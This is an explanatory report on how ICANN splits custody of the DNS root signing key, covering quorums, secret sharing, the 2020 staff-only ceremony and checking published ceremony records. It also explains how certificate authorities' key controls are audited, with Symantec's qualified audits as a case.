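The ceremony would have to come before training starts. If a developer encrypts its weights only after training, a checkpoint copied two months earlier stays readable, like the key on the engineer's laptop. Even with an early ceremony, encryption would protect only stored files, because processors need unencrypted weights to compute. Training also has to reload checkpoints after failures, so the HSM would have to be available at all hours and couldn't be kept in a safe between ceremonies, as a root key's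 HSM is.

The witness should also watch the developer lock a test file with the new key, then compare the fingerprint of the key that locked it with the one they wrote down. eMudhra's staff generated sound keys and then put different ones into service, and a developer could make the same mistake.

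## Splitting control of the DNS root key among people

A ceremony can show that staff created a key properly, but the key then has to stay usable for years. If one trusted employee could activate it alone, that employee could sign in secret, or could lose a card and leave everyone else unable to sign. Split custody addresses both risks by requiring several people to act together and appointing more people than the minimum needed. ICANN's arrangements for the KSK are probably the best-documented example, and in 2020 a broken lock and a pandemic strained them within three months of each other.

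### Who holds what

ICANN keeps the KSK in two guarded facilities, one in El Segundo, California, and one in Culpeper, Virginia. Each has a ceremony room and, reachable only through it, a cage called the safe room. The cage contains two safes. One is for the HSMs, and the other is for deposit boxes containing the smartcards that switch the HSMs on. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), six roles share access to all this:

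| Role | What each person holds | How many people | How many must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator (staff) | Half of the access to the safe room, and a guard key for the deposit boxes | At least 2 per facility | 1 |
| Internal witness (staff) | The other half of the access to the safe room | At least 2 per facility | 1 |
| Controller of the equipment safe (staff) | The combination | 2 per facility | 1 |
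| Controller of the credentials safe (staff) | The combination | 2 per facility | 1 |
| Crypto officer (volunteer) | A metal key to one deposit box | 7 per facility | 3 |
| Recovery Key Share Holder (volunteer) | A smartcard with one share of a backup key | 7 in total | 5, for recovery only |

A deposit box opens only with two keys, the officer's own and the administrator's guard key. Three officers who got into the cage by themselves could not open their boxes, and staff who opened both safes would still lack the officers' keys.

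IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* bars anyone from ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign from serving as an officer or share holder. The work is unpaid, apart from optional travel support and a stipend. IANA's current list, *Trusted Community Representatives*, has 14 officers from 13 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. IANA chooses them from applicants, so they aren't completely independent of ICANN, but none depends on ICANN for a salary.

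The October 2025 edition of IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* publishes the PIN for the officers' cards, 11223344. The design doesn't rely on the PIN for protection, although IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Password Policy* (2025) forbids passwords made of "common character sequences". A stranger who knows the PIN still needs three cards, which are inside bags, boxes, a safe and a cage. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), from another organisation that runs DNSSEC keys, includes the same number. A published PIN can't stop staff from using a card without its officer's help. A secret PIN would, but officers could forget it.

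The seven share holders each keep a card with part of the key that decrypts backups of the KSK. Staff keep the encrypted backups in the equipment safe, while the share holders keep their cards in places such as a bank near home. They would have to travel only in an emergency, for instance if every working HSM failed. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, each holder usually proves once a year that they still have their share by sending a photograph of it with a secret phrase that IANA has just supplied. If more than one share goes missing, IANA starts planning a new split. Five share holders could not recover the KSK without a backup from the safe.

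### How to share a secret

If a key is cut into pieces, losing one piece destroys the key, and each holder knows part of it. Threshold secret sharing avoids both problems. The best-known method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Whoever deals out the shares picks a random slope between 0 and 16, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 11 + 5*x*. The secret is the value of *y* when *x* is 0. The shares are the next three points:

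- Holder 1 gets 11 + 5 = 16.
- Holder 2 gets 11 + 10 = 21, which leaves 4.
- Holder 3 gets 11 + 15 = 26, which leaves 9.

The dealer then destroys the secret and the slope. If holders 1 and 2 later meet, they see that *y* changes from 16 to 4 in one step, so the slope is −12, or 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from holder 1's share gives 16 − 5 = 11, the secret. Holders 1 and 3 can also recover the secret. Their shares differ by −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps, so the slope is again 5.

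Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 16 when *x* is 1. If the secret were 0, a slope of 16 would fit. If it were 1, a slope of 15 would fit, and so on through all 17 possible secrets, each with exactly one slope. Since the dealer picked the slope at random, every secret remains equally likely, and holder 1 has no advantage over a stranger making a guess. More computing power wouldn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret to extract. (RSA, by contrast, is safe only because factoring large numbers is hard.)

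To let any five of seven people recover the secret, the dealer uses a curve with four random coefficients instead of a line with one. Five points determine the curve, while four reveal nothing about the secret. A real scheme uses far more than 17 possible values, so guessing the secret is infeasible.

Secret sharing protects a key only while it is in pieces. When enough holders combine their pieces, the whole key exists again, which is why IANA reassembles it inside an HSM. A quorum also doesn't control what an HSM signs once it is on, so IANA requires enough officers to stay in the room while the HSM is active and watch what staff do with it.

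### Why three of seven?

A higher threshold makes a conspiracy harder but a meeting easier to ruin. Suppose that each of the seven officers is corrupt with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* are corrupt is

C(7, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(7−*k*)

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from seven. Adding up the results for three, four, five, six and seven gives about 0.38%, or 1 in 266. Now suppose instead that each officer misses a ceremony with probability 10%. A quorum of three fails only if at least five are absent, which happens about 0.02% of the time. The same sums for other thresholds show the trade-off:

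| Officers needed, out of seven | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few turn up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 7 | less than 0.0000001% | 52% |

Requiring three people is sensible for a meeting that has to happen four times a year. Requiring five suits the recovery shares better, because ICANN rarely needs them and can create a replacement KSK if the holders can't come.

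The 5% is ICANN's own assumption. In the 2025 edition of its practice statement, IANA puts the chance of finding a colluding group at less than one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The officers alone only reduce the chance to 1 in 266, so most of the protection has to come from staff. With two people in each of the four staff roles, the chance that a given role includes at least one corrupt person is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that all four do is about 1 in 11,000. Multiplying this by the officers' 1 in 266 gives roughly 1 in 2.9 million, which is below IANA's limit of one in a million.

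Under its 2022 procedure, IANA prefers to have four administrators and four witnesses, who may serve both facilities. If all of them could take part in a plot, the figure would rise to about 1 in 810,000, slightly worse than one in a million. Spare staff make ceremonies easier to hold but also give a conspirator more people to recruit.

These probabilities can be multiplied together only if each person's dishonesty or absence is independent of everyone else's. Absences were not independent in 2020, when pandemic travel restrictions kept many keyholders from attending ceremonies.

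### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo were replacing the locks on the safes. One safe wouldn't open because its lock accepted the combination but the bolt didn't move, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020*, slides by the head of IANA (Davies, 2020). A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling through the lock.

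Meanwhile, the officers had flights home. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by an officer who was there, explains that three of them could stay, the minimum required. They held the ceremony on the evening of Saturday 15 February. If one more officer had needed to leave, ICANN would have had to reconvene later or change its plans for the next ceremony in Virginia.

That next ceremony, the forty-first, was due on 23 April. Davies (2020) reported in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a thread on a mailing list for DNS operators, that by the end of March some participants had withdrawn and others couldn't get flights. Moonesamy (2020), an officer from Mauritius, replied that the country where they lived had suspended flights. The officers' absences all had the same cause, so having seven officers was little help. If there is a 1% chance of an event that keeps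 everyone at home, the chance of having no quorum is at least 1%. That is more than fifty times the figure in the table, and recruiting extra officers would barely reduce it.

Spreading the officers around the world is a sensible defence against collusion, because people with different employers and governments are harder to bribe or threaten together. But Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in a pandemic. Staff can reach the building more easily, but they share an employer, so one executive could put pressure on all of them.

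ICANN couldn't wait, because without new signatures, computers that check DNSSEC would have started rejecting genuine answers in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), a board resolution of 16 April, set out four options, from holding the ceremony as planned to suspending DNSSEC signing at the root. The committee in charge of the practice statement had already amended it on 6 April to allow a ceremony without officers present.

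Four officers then sent their deposit-box keys to four different staff members in the Los Angeles area. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, each officer wrapped the key in opaque material and sealed it in a tamper-evident bag. Staff were to leave the bag shut until the ceremony, when the officer could check it over video. Afterwards, staff would wrap the keys again and return them by courier.

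ICANN moved the ceremony to El Segundo and held it on 23 April with seven staff in the room. Officers followed on a private video call and could interrupt, and the public could watch a live stream. Staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three to avoid another meeting that year, and ICANN released them one quarter at a time. Stockpiling signatures carried some risk, but much less than leaving the key active would have. Each signature covers a particular set of keys and is valid for at most 21 days, so a thief with the stockpile couldn't have signed anything new.

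### Could staff manage without the officers?

The April ceremony worked because the cards had stayed on ICANN's premises, in boxes whose keys the officers take home. *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* (Kolkman, 2015), an earlier account by an officer, explains that in an emergency staff could drill the boxes, rip open the bags and use the cards.

ICANN's board resolution described the facilities as "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies". Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), the plan is still for staff to film themselves drilling the boxes if officers can't attend, the ceremony can't wait, and there isn't time for the officers to send their keys. Staff had already drilled two boxes before 2020, after the officers who used them resigned.

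When Davies presented the contingency plan to the mailing list in March, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without the officers there would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. In a later message, Myasoedov explained that staff could perform any operation with the KSK without the officers physically present. On this view, the three-of-seven rule is a promise by ICANN about how it will behave, because someone with a drill can get round it.

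Davies replied that trust was never supposed to rest on the officers alone. Anyone could watch the ceremonies, an outside firm had given a clean audit opinion every year since 2010, and IANA published the footage, software and logs. The officers would also monitor their credentials remotely. These are real safeguards, but most of them cover what happens during a ceremony, and someone misusing the key would presumably do so outside an announced one.

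Kumari (2020) pointed out in the same thread that even if everyone agreed a ceremony had gone perfectly, staff would still have a "big pile-o-keys" after the cameras were off. They could put numbered seals over the new locks, but then security would depend on stickers signed by the people with the keys. Kisteleki (2020) concluded that nobody could prove that nothing bad had happened afterwards, and that some trust was unavoidable.

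Under IANA's current disaster procedure, officers attend an extra ceremony once enough of them can travel again, and receive new keys to their boxes. If staff also changed the locks, any copy made of an old key while it was in Los Angeles would no longer work. But staff test the locks and hand over the keys, so each officer has to trust that nobody kept a spare. IANA has become more open about this sort of work, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes scripts and video even for maintenance on the safes.

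Mailing the keys was better than drilling the boxes open because it required four officers to cooperate. But the officers had no veto, since ICANN could have drilled the boxes if they had refused.

### Preventing misuse or exposing it

The split does prevent some misuse. A single administrator can't enter the safe room, a safe controller can't get there without an escort, and neither can open the other safe controllers' safes. An outsider would have to defeat all of these barriers. But if people in all four staff roles worked together, the officers' boxes would only slow them down. In the earlier calculation, removing the officers raises the odds of a successful conspiracy from 1 in 2.9 million to 1 in 11,000, and even that figure holds only if colleagues turn corrupt independently.

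The officers mainly add a good chance that somebody would notice unauthorized access. In his slides, Davies describes undetected access as "what we are primarily designing against", because ICANN can replace the KSK if it learns of a break-in. Drilling leaves damage, and conspirators who copied a metal key would still have to open a sealed bag and swap the bag for one with the same number. Kolkman described checking the bag and box for signs of tampering as an important part of an officer's job.

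A bag could go uninspected for months, because officers typically attend only one or two ceremonies a year. Video and entry records might reveal a break-in sooner, but ICANN's own staff look after them between audits. Any forged signatures might never be discovered, because an attacker could send them only to chosen victims, and DNSSEC has no public logs like those for certificates.

Replacing the key would also be difficult. IANA says it can publish an emergency key within 48 hours, but computers worldwide would still have the old one. If the KSK were lost, IANA plans to give their operators at least 30 days to add the new key. Even a planned replacement is slow. ICANN generated KSK-2024 in April 2024 and did not put it into service until October 2026.

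The recovery shares come closer to real prevention because their holders keep them far from ICANN's staff. However, the 2025 practice statement allows five crypto officers to take the place of five share holders when rebuilding the key that protects transfers between the newer HSMs. If the officers keep those shares in their deposit boxes with their other credentials, staff could drill the boxes open and take the shares too.

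ICANN could give the officers a real veto by letting each choose a secret PIN. In April 2020, they could have read their PINs out over the phone. ICANN would then have needed their consent, though it would also have had to change the PINs afterwards. But if a disaster left fewer than three officers reachable, ICANN couldn't use its own key. Its board thought a missed ceremony would cause DNS failures around the world, so ICANN understandably prefers a lock it can break in public over an unbreakable one. That choice depends on being able to replace the key after a theft, which nobody can do with copied model weights.

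## Checking a DNS root key ceremony from its published records

ICANN can break into its own safes, so outsiders need some other reason to trust it, and the main one it offers is its ceremony records. IANA publishes the scripts, video and computer logs, and anyone with a laptop can check them against each other in a weekend. Ceremony 61, held in Culpeper on 30 April 2026, is a good one to practise on because it took place during a key replacement.

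### What IANA publishes

IANA lists 20 files for ceremony 61. They come to about 12 gigabytes, nearly all of it video, and include scripts and footage of maintenance on both safes the day before. Most are useful only when compared with something else:

| Record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Proposed script | The annotated script |
| Annotated script | The footage, and the times in the logs |
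| Footage from three cameras | The annotated script |
| System image (all the software the signing computer ran) and its hash | A hash of the image that the checker computes |
| Three signing logs | The keys and signatures that the root servers publish |
| Logs from the signing computer and the HSM | The signing logs and the annotated script |
| Destruction certificates for two old HSMs | The records of earlier and later ceremonies |

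The files take a few days to appear. Foley (2026), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced the records of ceremony 60 eight days after it took place. That ceremony produced signatures for the quarter starting on 1 April, so anyone who checked the records promptly had almost six weeks to report a problem before anyone relied on the signatures.

### Going through the files

1. Compare the two scripts. IANA, in *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025), advises observers to read the draft before they watch. During the ceremony, the internal witness initials each completed step and writes down the time. Look for missing initials, times that run backwards and handwritten changes.

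2. Compare the annotated script with the footage. The names of the signing logs include the times 18:43, 18:49 and 18:54 UTC, so a checker can go straight to that part of the recording. It is also worth watching staff take the HSM out of its numbered bag and seal it in a new one. The new number should match the one that staff read out the next time they open the bag.

3. Compute the hash of the system image. It should match the published hash, but the two files are on the same web page, so anyone able to replace one could probably replace both. A better test is to build the image from source code. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) gives public addresses for the code, and IANA designed the image so that everyone who builds it should get the same hash. The image also contains a software library from the HSM's manufacturer, which a checker has to take on trust.

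4. Compare the signing logs with the root itself, as described below.

5. Trace the old HSMs. Ceremony 61 included the destruction of two devices called HSM5E and HSM6E. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 49* (2023) lists a signing log from HSM5E, so that device held a working copy of the KSK in April 2023. Its name should not turn up in any later signing log. The certificate of destruction is weaker evidence, since it is only as good as the word of whoever signed it.

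### Matching the logs to the root

Four times a year, Verisign sends ICANN a signing request with the ZSKs it plans to use in the next quarter. Each request covers nine slots of about ten days, as CircleID explains. At the ceremony, ICANN uses the KSK to sign a set of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap.

An outsider can query any root server for the root's current set of public keys. The command `dig . DNSKEY +dnssec`, which uses the free program dig, returns the keys, the signature over them, the signature's start and expiry dates, and a number called a key tag that indicates which key made the signature.

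Ceremony 61 covered July to September. On 15 July 2026, a checker should have seen the key set for the second slot, with a signature valid from 11 July to 1 August and the tag 20326, which belongs to KSK-2017. The signing log should give the same dates and tags for that slot. If the root servers had published a valid signature over a ZSK that was not in the log, somebody would have either used the KSK without recording it or left something out of the records.

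Root servers publish only the current set of keys, so checking an old ceremony requires a saved copy of the root's data. Key tags can't identify a key securely, because there are only 65,536 of them and an attacker could keep generating keys until one had the right tag. Comparing the full public keys avoids this problem.

The footage should also show how staff established that the request came from Verisign. Under IANA's 2022 procedure, either a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out the request's hash, or the signing software traces the request back to the previous one. Without this step, staff could use the KSK to sign an impostor's keys even if they did everything else correctly.

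### Exceptions to the script

The internal witness records anything the script did not anticipate as an exception. Exceptions are common. In an account of ceremony 57 published by LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, a crypto officer wrote that it was the first ceremony with no exceptions since they had taken the role two years earlier.

IANA (2026) reports that the root KSK has had sixteen consecutive "exception-free" audits, the latest for a period ending in November 2025. Ceremony scripts can still record exceptions. Auditors use the word for a control that failed, but an exception to a script can be any departure from the planned steps, so a checker who finds one in a script has not necessarily found a problem.

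In February 2020, a jammed safe forced staff to change their plans. When this happens, a checker should ask who approved the change, whether the footage matches the written explanation, and whether an HSM or an officer's card was ever out of view. A ceremony with several well-explained exceptions may deserve more trust than one with suspiciously few.

### Why ceremony 61 produced three signing logs

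A normal ceremony needs only one signing log. Ceremony 61 produced three because ICANN was replacing KSK-2017 with KSK-2024 and wanted to be able to change that plan without bringing the participants back to Culpeper.

The titles of the logs use letters from ICANN's *2017 KSK Rollover Operational Implementation Plan* (2016), which it wrote for the first replacement of the root key. In phase C, only the old KSK is in the root. In phase D, the new public key is there too, but the old key still does the signing. The new key takes over in phase E, and ICANN revokes the old one in phase F. The three logs from ceremony 61 therefore cover these possibilities:

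| Log | What ICANN could do with the signatures |
|---|---|
| D to D | Keep the new key in the root without using it, as planned |
| D to C | Remove the new key if it caused trouble between July and September |
| C to C | Keep the new key out, if ICANN had already removed it in May or June |

None of these put the new key into use. ICANN signed the change to it at the next ceremony, on 12 August. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists four logs. "Forward Phase D to E" is for the change, and the other three cover delaying it, reversing it or continuing an earlier reversal.

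With nine slots in each log, staff at ceremony 61 produced 27 signatures, nine of which would be published if everything went to plan. The other 18 were legitimate but never appeared in the root. A checker can therefore test whether the logs contain every published signature, but can't expect all the logged ones to appear in the root.

### Replacing the 2017 key

On 13 April 2023, IANA announced that the manufacturer of its HSMs was leaving the business and that the devices could not export a key to another company's product. A copy of the notice survives in *DNS Security and Key Ceremonies*, a thread on a forum for domain-name traders. Two weeks later, IANA still used those HSMs to generate KSK-2023, ICANN's first attempt at a successor key, but it later abandoned the key.

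The public half of its replacement, KSK-2024, first appeared in the root on 11 January 2025. Most resolvers, the computers that look up names and check DNSSEC signatures for other computers, can automatically start trusting a new key once they have seen it in the root for 30 days under a valid signature from the old key. By July 2026, according to Wessels and Arends, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they hold had KSK-2024. Resolvers that don't report may have been less prepared.

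A resolver that trusts only the old root key rejects genuine answers as soon as the new key takes over. ICANN postponed the first replacement from October 2017 to October 2018 because confusing reports from resolvers left it unsure whether enough resolvers were ready.

The second key replacement took place as scheduled on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, gives the time of the switch as 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had finished the change and was assessing reports that some systems had been affected. The problems were evidently not serious enough for ICANN to reverse the change. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) shows that on 12 November staff prepared the next phase, in which ICANN revokes the old key.

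Anyone could see the switch, because the tag on the root's signature changed from 20326 to 38696. A checker can also trace KSK-2024 to its origin, because IANA's procedure requires staff to announce a new key's fingerprint to the witnesses. If the fingerprint from April 2024 matches the key now in the root, then ICANN did not make eMudhra's mistake of generating one key and putting another into service.

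KSK-2017 no longer signs anything for ICANN, but resolvers will accept a forgery made with it until it is revoked. IANA plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root on 22 March. Some resolvers will probably accept forgeries for much longer. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the 2010 key seven years after ICANN revoked it. Checkers should therefore keep tracking the HSMs and backups that hold an old key after it stops signing.

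### What the records can't show

Nobody outside ICANN can count how many times the KSK has been used. Ceremony 61 produced 18 unused signatures, and when staff set up a new HSM, they test it by having it sign a duplicate of the ceremony's request. The form of RSA used in DNSSEC always gives the same signature for the same input, so the public can't tell from the root whether the KSK signed a set of keys once or five times.

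A more serious problem is that the signing logs cover only what the ceremony computer did. If conspirators took an HSM out at night and connected it to another computer, the logs would not show it. The remaining evidence would be camera footage and door records. ICANN's own staff collect these under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit and Accountability Policy* (2025), and the internal witness oversees the collection.

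The conspirators would not have to publish the forgery in the root either, since they could sign a ZSK of their own and show it only to chosen victims. The published records would still be useful if a victim saved the forged keys, though resolvers normally discard such data after a short time. Anyone could then confirm that the signature was valid and that the key set was missing from ICANN's logs, and ICANN would have to explain how somebody had used its key. Without the logs, ICANN could say that the signature came from an unused back-out plan.

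Good custody also doesn't help if someone can work out the private key from the public one. The root still uses RSA, and an attacker who found a practical way to break it at the KSK's size could forge signatures without entering the Culpeper facility. Every ceremony record would still be accurate. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) proposes replacing RSA with ECDSA, starting with a new key in 2027 and ending with the destruction of the old one in 2030. ICANN acknowledges that it has no established way to change the root's algorithm, so it would have to improvise if RSA were suddenly broken.

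There seems to be no public count of the outsiders who check ceremony records, and no published account by anyone who has worked through all the files from ceremony 61. Probably only a few DNS specialists have done so. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) reports 12 submissions when ICANN asked the public about changing the root's algorithm.

If even one person checked the records regularly, ICANN's staff could no longer assume that a discrepancy would go unnoticed. The work is tedious but not difficult, and there are only about four ceremonies a year. A university networking course could assign the check of each one as coursework.

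## Auditing a certificate authority's key controls over a year

ICANN can publish a record of nearly everything it does with the DNS root key because it uses the key so rarely. A CA's issuing keys sign website certificates continuously, on systems that many employees may be able to reach, so no CA could invite witnesses to every signing. Root programs instead require each CA to hire an outside auditor to examine the year's work afterwards.

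### From management's assertion to an auditor's opinion

Most CAs outside Europe use WebTrust. According to CPA Canada's *Overview of WebTrust services*, the American and Canadian accounting institutes created the scheme, and CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, now manages it and enrols the firms that may perform the audits. The first criteria came out in July 2000, according to the history in CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019). Mozilla's root store policy requires a CA that wants Firefox to trust its website certificates to have at least three WebTrust audits a year: one of its general operations, one of its network security, and one of its compliance with the Baseline Requirements.

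As in BDO's report on the Let's Encrypt ceremony, the auditor gives an opinion on a written assertion by management. Here, management asserts that the CA's controls met the criteria. The criteria set goals and leave most of the methods to the CA. The CA has to keep private keys confidential in storage, let only people in trusted roles back them up or recover them, activate them only for their intended purpose, and check the backgrounds of the staff it trusts. The auditor finds out how the CA pursues each goal and whether its methods work.

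Suppose a CA allows only people on an approved list to enter the room with the HSMs, and only in pairs. Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Guidance* lists the usual ways to test such a rule, including inquiry, inspection, observation, reperformance and sampling. The auditor could ask the security manager how names get onto the list, compare the list with the permissions in the badge system, watch a pair go in, and try the door with one badge. They could also pick 40 entries from the year's door log and check each for a second badge and an approved reason.

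If the tests go well, the auditor gives a clean opinion, which accountants call unqualified. If they don't, the opinion is qualified, as SSL.com's was in 2016, and names the exceptions. (Confusingly, a "qualified auditor" is a competent one.)

Many European CAs use standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. An accredited assessment firm checks the CA against them and posts an "audit attestation letter" on its own website, so the CA can't alter it. Mozilla accepts either kind of audit.

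### A year without gaps

A point-in-time audit covers the CA's controls on one date. A period audit, which normally covers a year, also tests whether those controls worked throughout the period. If a CA gave a contractor sole access to a key in March and withdrew it in May, a point-in-time auditor could visit in June and correctly report that nobody had sole access. A period auditor should also check the record of permission changes, and might find the contractor's earlier access there.

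Mozilla accepts a point-in-time audit only as confirmation that a CA has fixed problems an auditor found earlier. Period audits must follow one another without a gap, from the day the CA generates a key until Mozilla stops trusting it. This requirement covers "parked" keys, which a CA has generated but not yet put in a certificate. The auditor identifies each parked key by the hash of its public half, so a CA can't leave a spare key out of the audits for five years and then present it as new.

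CCADB (2026), the policy of a database that several root programs share, gives a CA 92 days after the end of the audit period to publish its audit. Root programs enforce this deadline strictly. D-Trust (2026), a German CA, had to file a public incident report because it uploaded its audit letters on 19 January 2026 instead of 7 January.

Even when a CA meets the deadline, the public might not read about improper access gained on the first day of an audit period until 15 months later.

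### What a sample can find

An auditor can't examine every use of a busy key. If a fraction *f* of the events in a log are improper and the auditor picks one at random, the chance that it is proper is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* picks are all proper is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one improper event is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Events checked | 5% of events improper | 1% improper | 1 in 10,000 improper |
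|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 300 | More than 99.99% | 95% | 3% |

Sampling is good at finding repeated lapses. If staff skip the second approval for one signature in a hundred, an auditor who checks 300 signatures will probably find at least one case. But if a log of 10,000 events contains a single theft, an auditor who checks 300 events will miss it 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to read 9,500 entries.

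A clean sample also doesn't prove that every event was proper. If 100 of the 10,000 events were improper, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none of them.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every improper event in the sample, but a careful thief would attach a plausible reason to the request. If the auditor recognises only half of the events disguised this way, the 95% in the table falls to 78%. Sampling the log also cannot find an event that the thief kept out of it.

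Auditors have a much better chance of establishing who *could* use a key. A CA with 40 people in trusted roles can hand over the whole list, and the auditor can check every name against an approval instead of sampling. The auditor would also need the year's changes to the list and the names of any administrators who could add themselves to it.

The difference matters even more for model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once. If a developer's storage logs contained a million reads and one was a theft, a sample of 300 would have a 0.03% chance of including it. An auditor would do better to examine every account with permission to copy the weights.

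### Who can use the root keys, according to two public reports

ICANN's auditors follow another American scheme, SOC, which has a detailed report, SOC 2, and a shorter public one, SOC 3. According to IANA's *Audit Programs*, the KSK gets a SOC 3 report, while the systems IANA uses to manage its registries get both reports. IANA's list of KSK audits goes back to June 2010 without a gap.

ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to 30 November 2023 covers access in more detail than a typical WebTrust report. ICANN describes each trusted role, repeats the three-of-seven rule for smartcards, and explains who controls each layer of the building. IANA (2024) names the auditor as RSM US LLP, which gave a clean opinion.

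In the report, ICANN defines the audited system as running only from the start of a ceremony to its close, which leaves out the time when misuse is most likely. ICANN mentions the badge readers, cameras and motion alarms that guard the rooms at other times, but it leaves the physical access systems and the reviews by security staff out of its formal description, so a reader can't tell how thoroughly RSM tested them. RSM also did not examine Equinix, which houses both facilities and controls their outer layers of security.

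RSM signed its opinion on 16 July 2024, 229 days after the period ended. A CA that took that long would have had to explain itself publicly, but no root program sets deadlines for ICANN.

ICANN's unbroken run of clean audits includes 2020, the year of the drilled safe and the staff-only ceremony. The auditors did not necessarily fail, because they test whether an organisation keeps to its commitments, and ICANN had changed the relevant one in advance. A clean opinion therefore doesn't mean that the year was uneventful.

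A more recent example covers the ZSK. Grant Thornton signed Verisign's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) for Service Organizations* on 6 March 2026, and it covers the whole of 2025. A reader who wants to know who can use the key would learn the following:

| Question | What Verisign discloses | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does Verisign trust? | Six groups of staff, including system administrators, engineers and some executives, in a list that isn't exhaustive | How many people are in each group |
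| How do people become trusted? | They pass an enhanced background check and show government identification in person | How often Verisign repeats the check |
| How many must act together? | "Multiple" people to reach the HSMs and key material, and at least two to destroy a key | How many it takes to activate a key |
| Where are the keys? | In online HSMs in locked cabinets, and offline HSMs in sealed bags and safes | How many HSMs and backups there are |
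| What happens to old keys? | They stay in the HSMs, and Verisign never reactivates them | How anyone confirms this |
| What did the auditor test? | Whether the controls were effective, in general terms | Which tests Grant Thornton ran, on how many events, and with what results |

The locked cabinets stop someone from carrying off an online HSM, but not from sending it data to sign. An outsider would want to know which accounts and programs can send it data, and a list of trusted departments gives only a rough idea of that.

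Both auditors also warn that controls can fail through human error or "circumvention". This is standard wording, but it describes the case that worries outsiders most, in which several trusted people collude to get round the rules.

WebTrust reports usually leave the details of key access to the CA's certification practice statement (CPS), which helps only readers who can obtain it. In a report dated 19 February 2026, CertiPath (2026) lists two versions of a CPS that it restricts to "authorized program members". A CA in a browser's root store couldn't restrict its CPS this way, since it must be public.

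### Symantec's qualified audits

In 2015 Symantec was one of the world's largest CAs. Its audits for the year to 30 November 2015, which Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* summarises, included these exceptions:

- Employees without authorisation had access to systems that could issue certificates.
- Staff had not reviewed application and system logs.
- Symantec had not renewed background checks on trusted staff.
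- It had not kept physical security records for long enough.
- It had issued test certificates for domains that it neither owned nor controlled.

The first two are worse in combination, because if the wrong people can issue certificates, a CA needs to read its logs to find out whether they have done so. The access also mattered in practice. Symantec admitted that some quality-assurance staff could use old tools to request test certificates, which it then issued without review by the people responsible for checking applicants.

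The auditors may not have discovered all these problems themselves. Symantec said it discovered the unauthorised access in September 2015, the same month it found and stopped the test certificates for other people's registered domains. But the audits put the problems in public documents that every root program could read.

Mozilla raised no objection when it received them, and later concluded that its silence made it unreasonable to punish Symantec just because the exceptions existed.

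Symantec fixed the log reviews in January 2016 and dealt with the last case of unauthorised access in June, after what it called an extensive security review. Renewing the background checks also took until June because it required an internal reorganisation. Some people therefore still had access they shouldn't have had for about nine months after Symantec discovered the problem, and Mozilla did not press it to move faster.

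The next year Symantec split its audit into two periods. The report for December 2015 to mid-June 2016 repeated many or all of the old exceptions, while the one for the rest of the year was mostly clean. Mozilla guessed that Symantec wanted to avoid a qualified report covering the whole of 2016. That is plausible, but the first period also ended about when Symantec finished its repairs, and readers benefit from knowing that the controls worked from then on. Mozilla's current policy sets a maximum length for audit periods but no minimum, so another CA could do the same.

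CCADB's policy now states that exceptions alone are generally not a reason to remove a CA. This is sensible because automatic removal would encourage CAs to look for lenient auditors and hide problems from them, but it means someone at a root program has to read each qualified report and ask when the CA will fix the problems. Auditors must also list every incident and finding that was open during the period, and they may no longer call a breach of the rules an "opportunity for improvement".

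### The CA pays its own auditor

A CA chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different firm the next year, so an auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to give the CA the benefit of the doubt. The CA also has some control over what the auditor examines, and one of Symantec's partners narrowed its audit to save money. DigiNotar had passed its audits before its 2011 break-in.

Root programs limit a CA's control over who audits it and what the audit covers. Mozilla can refuse an auditor who meets all the formal requirements, or make a CA pay for a second audit by another firm. Each report must come with details of the audit team's experience and an explanation of what obliges the team to be independent. The auditor must also state which sites they did not visit, and confirm that the audit covered the systems used to issue every certificate of the relevant types.

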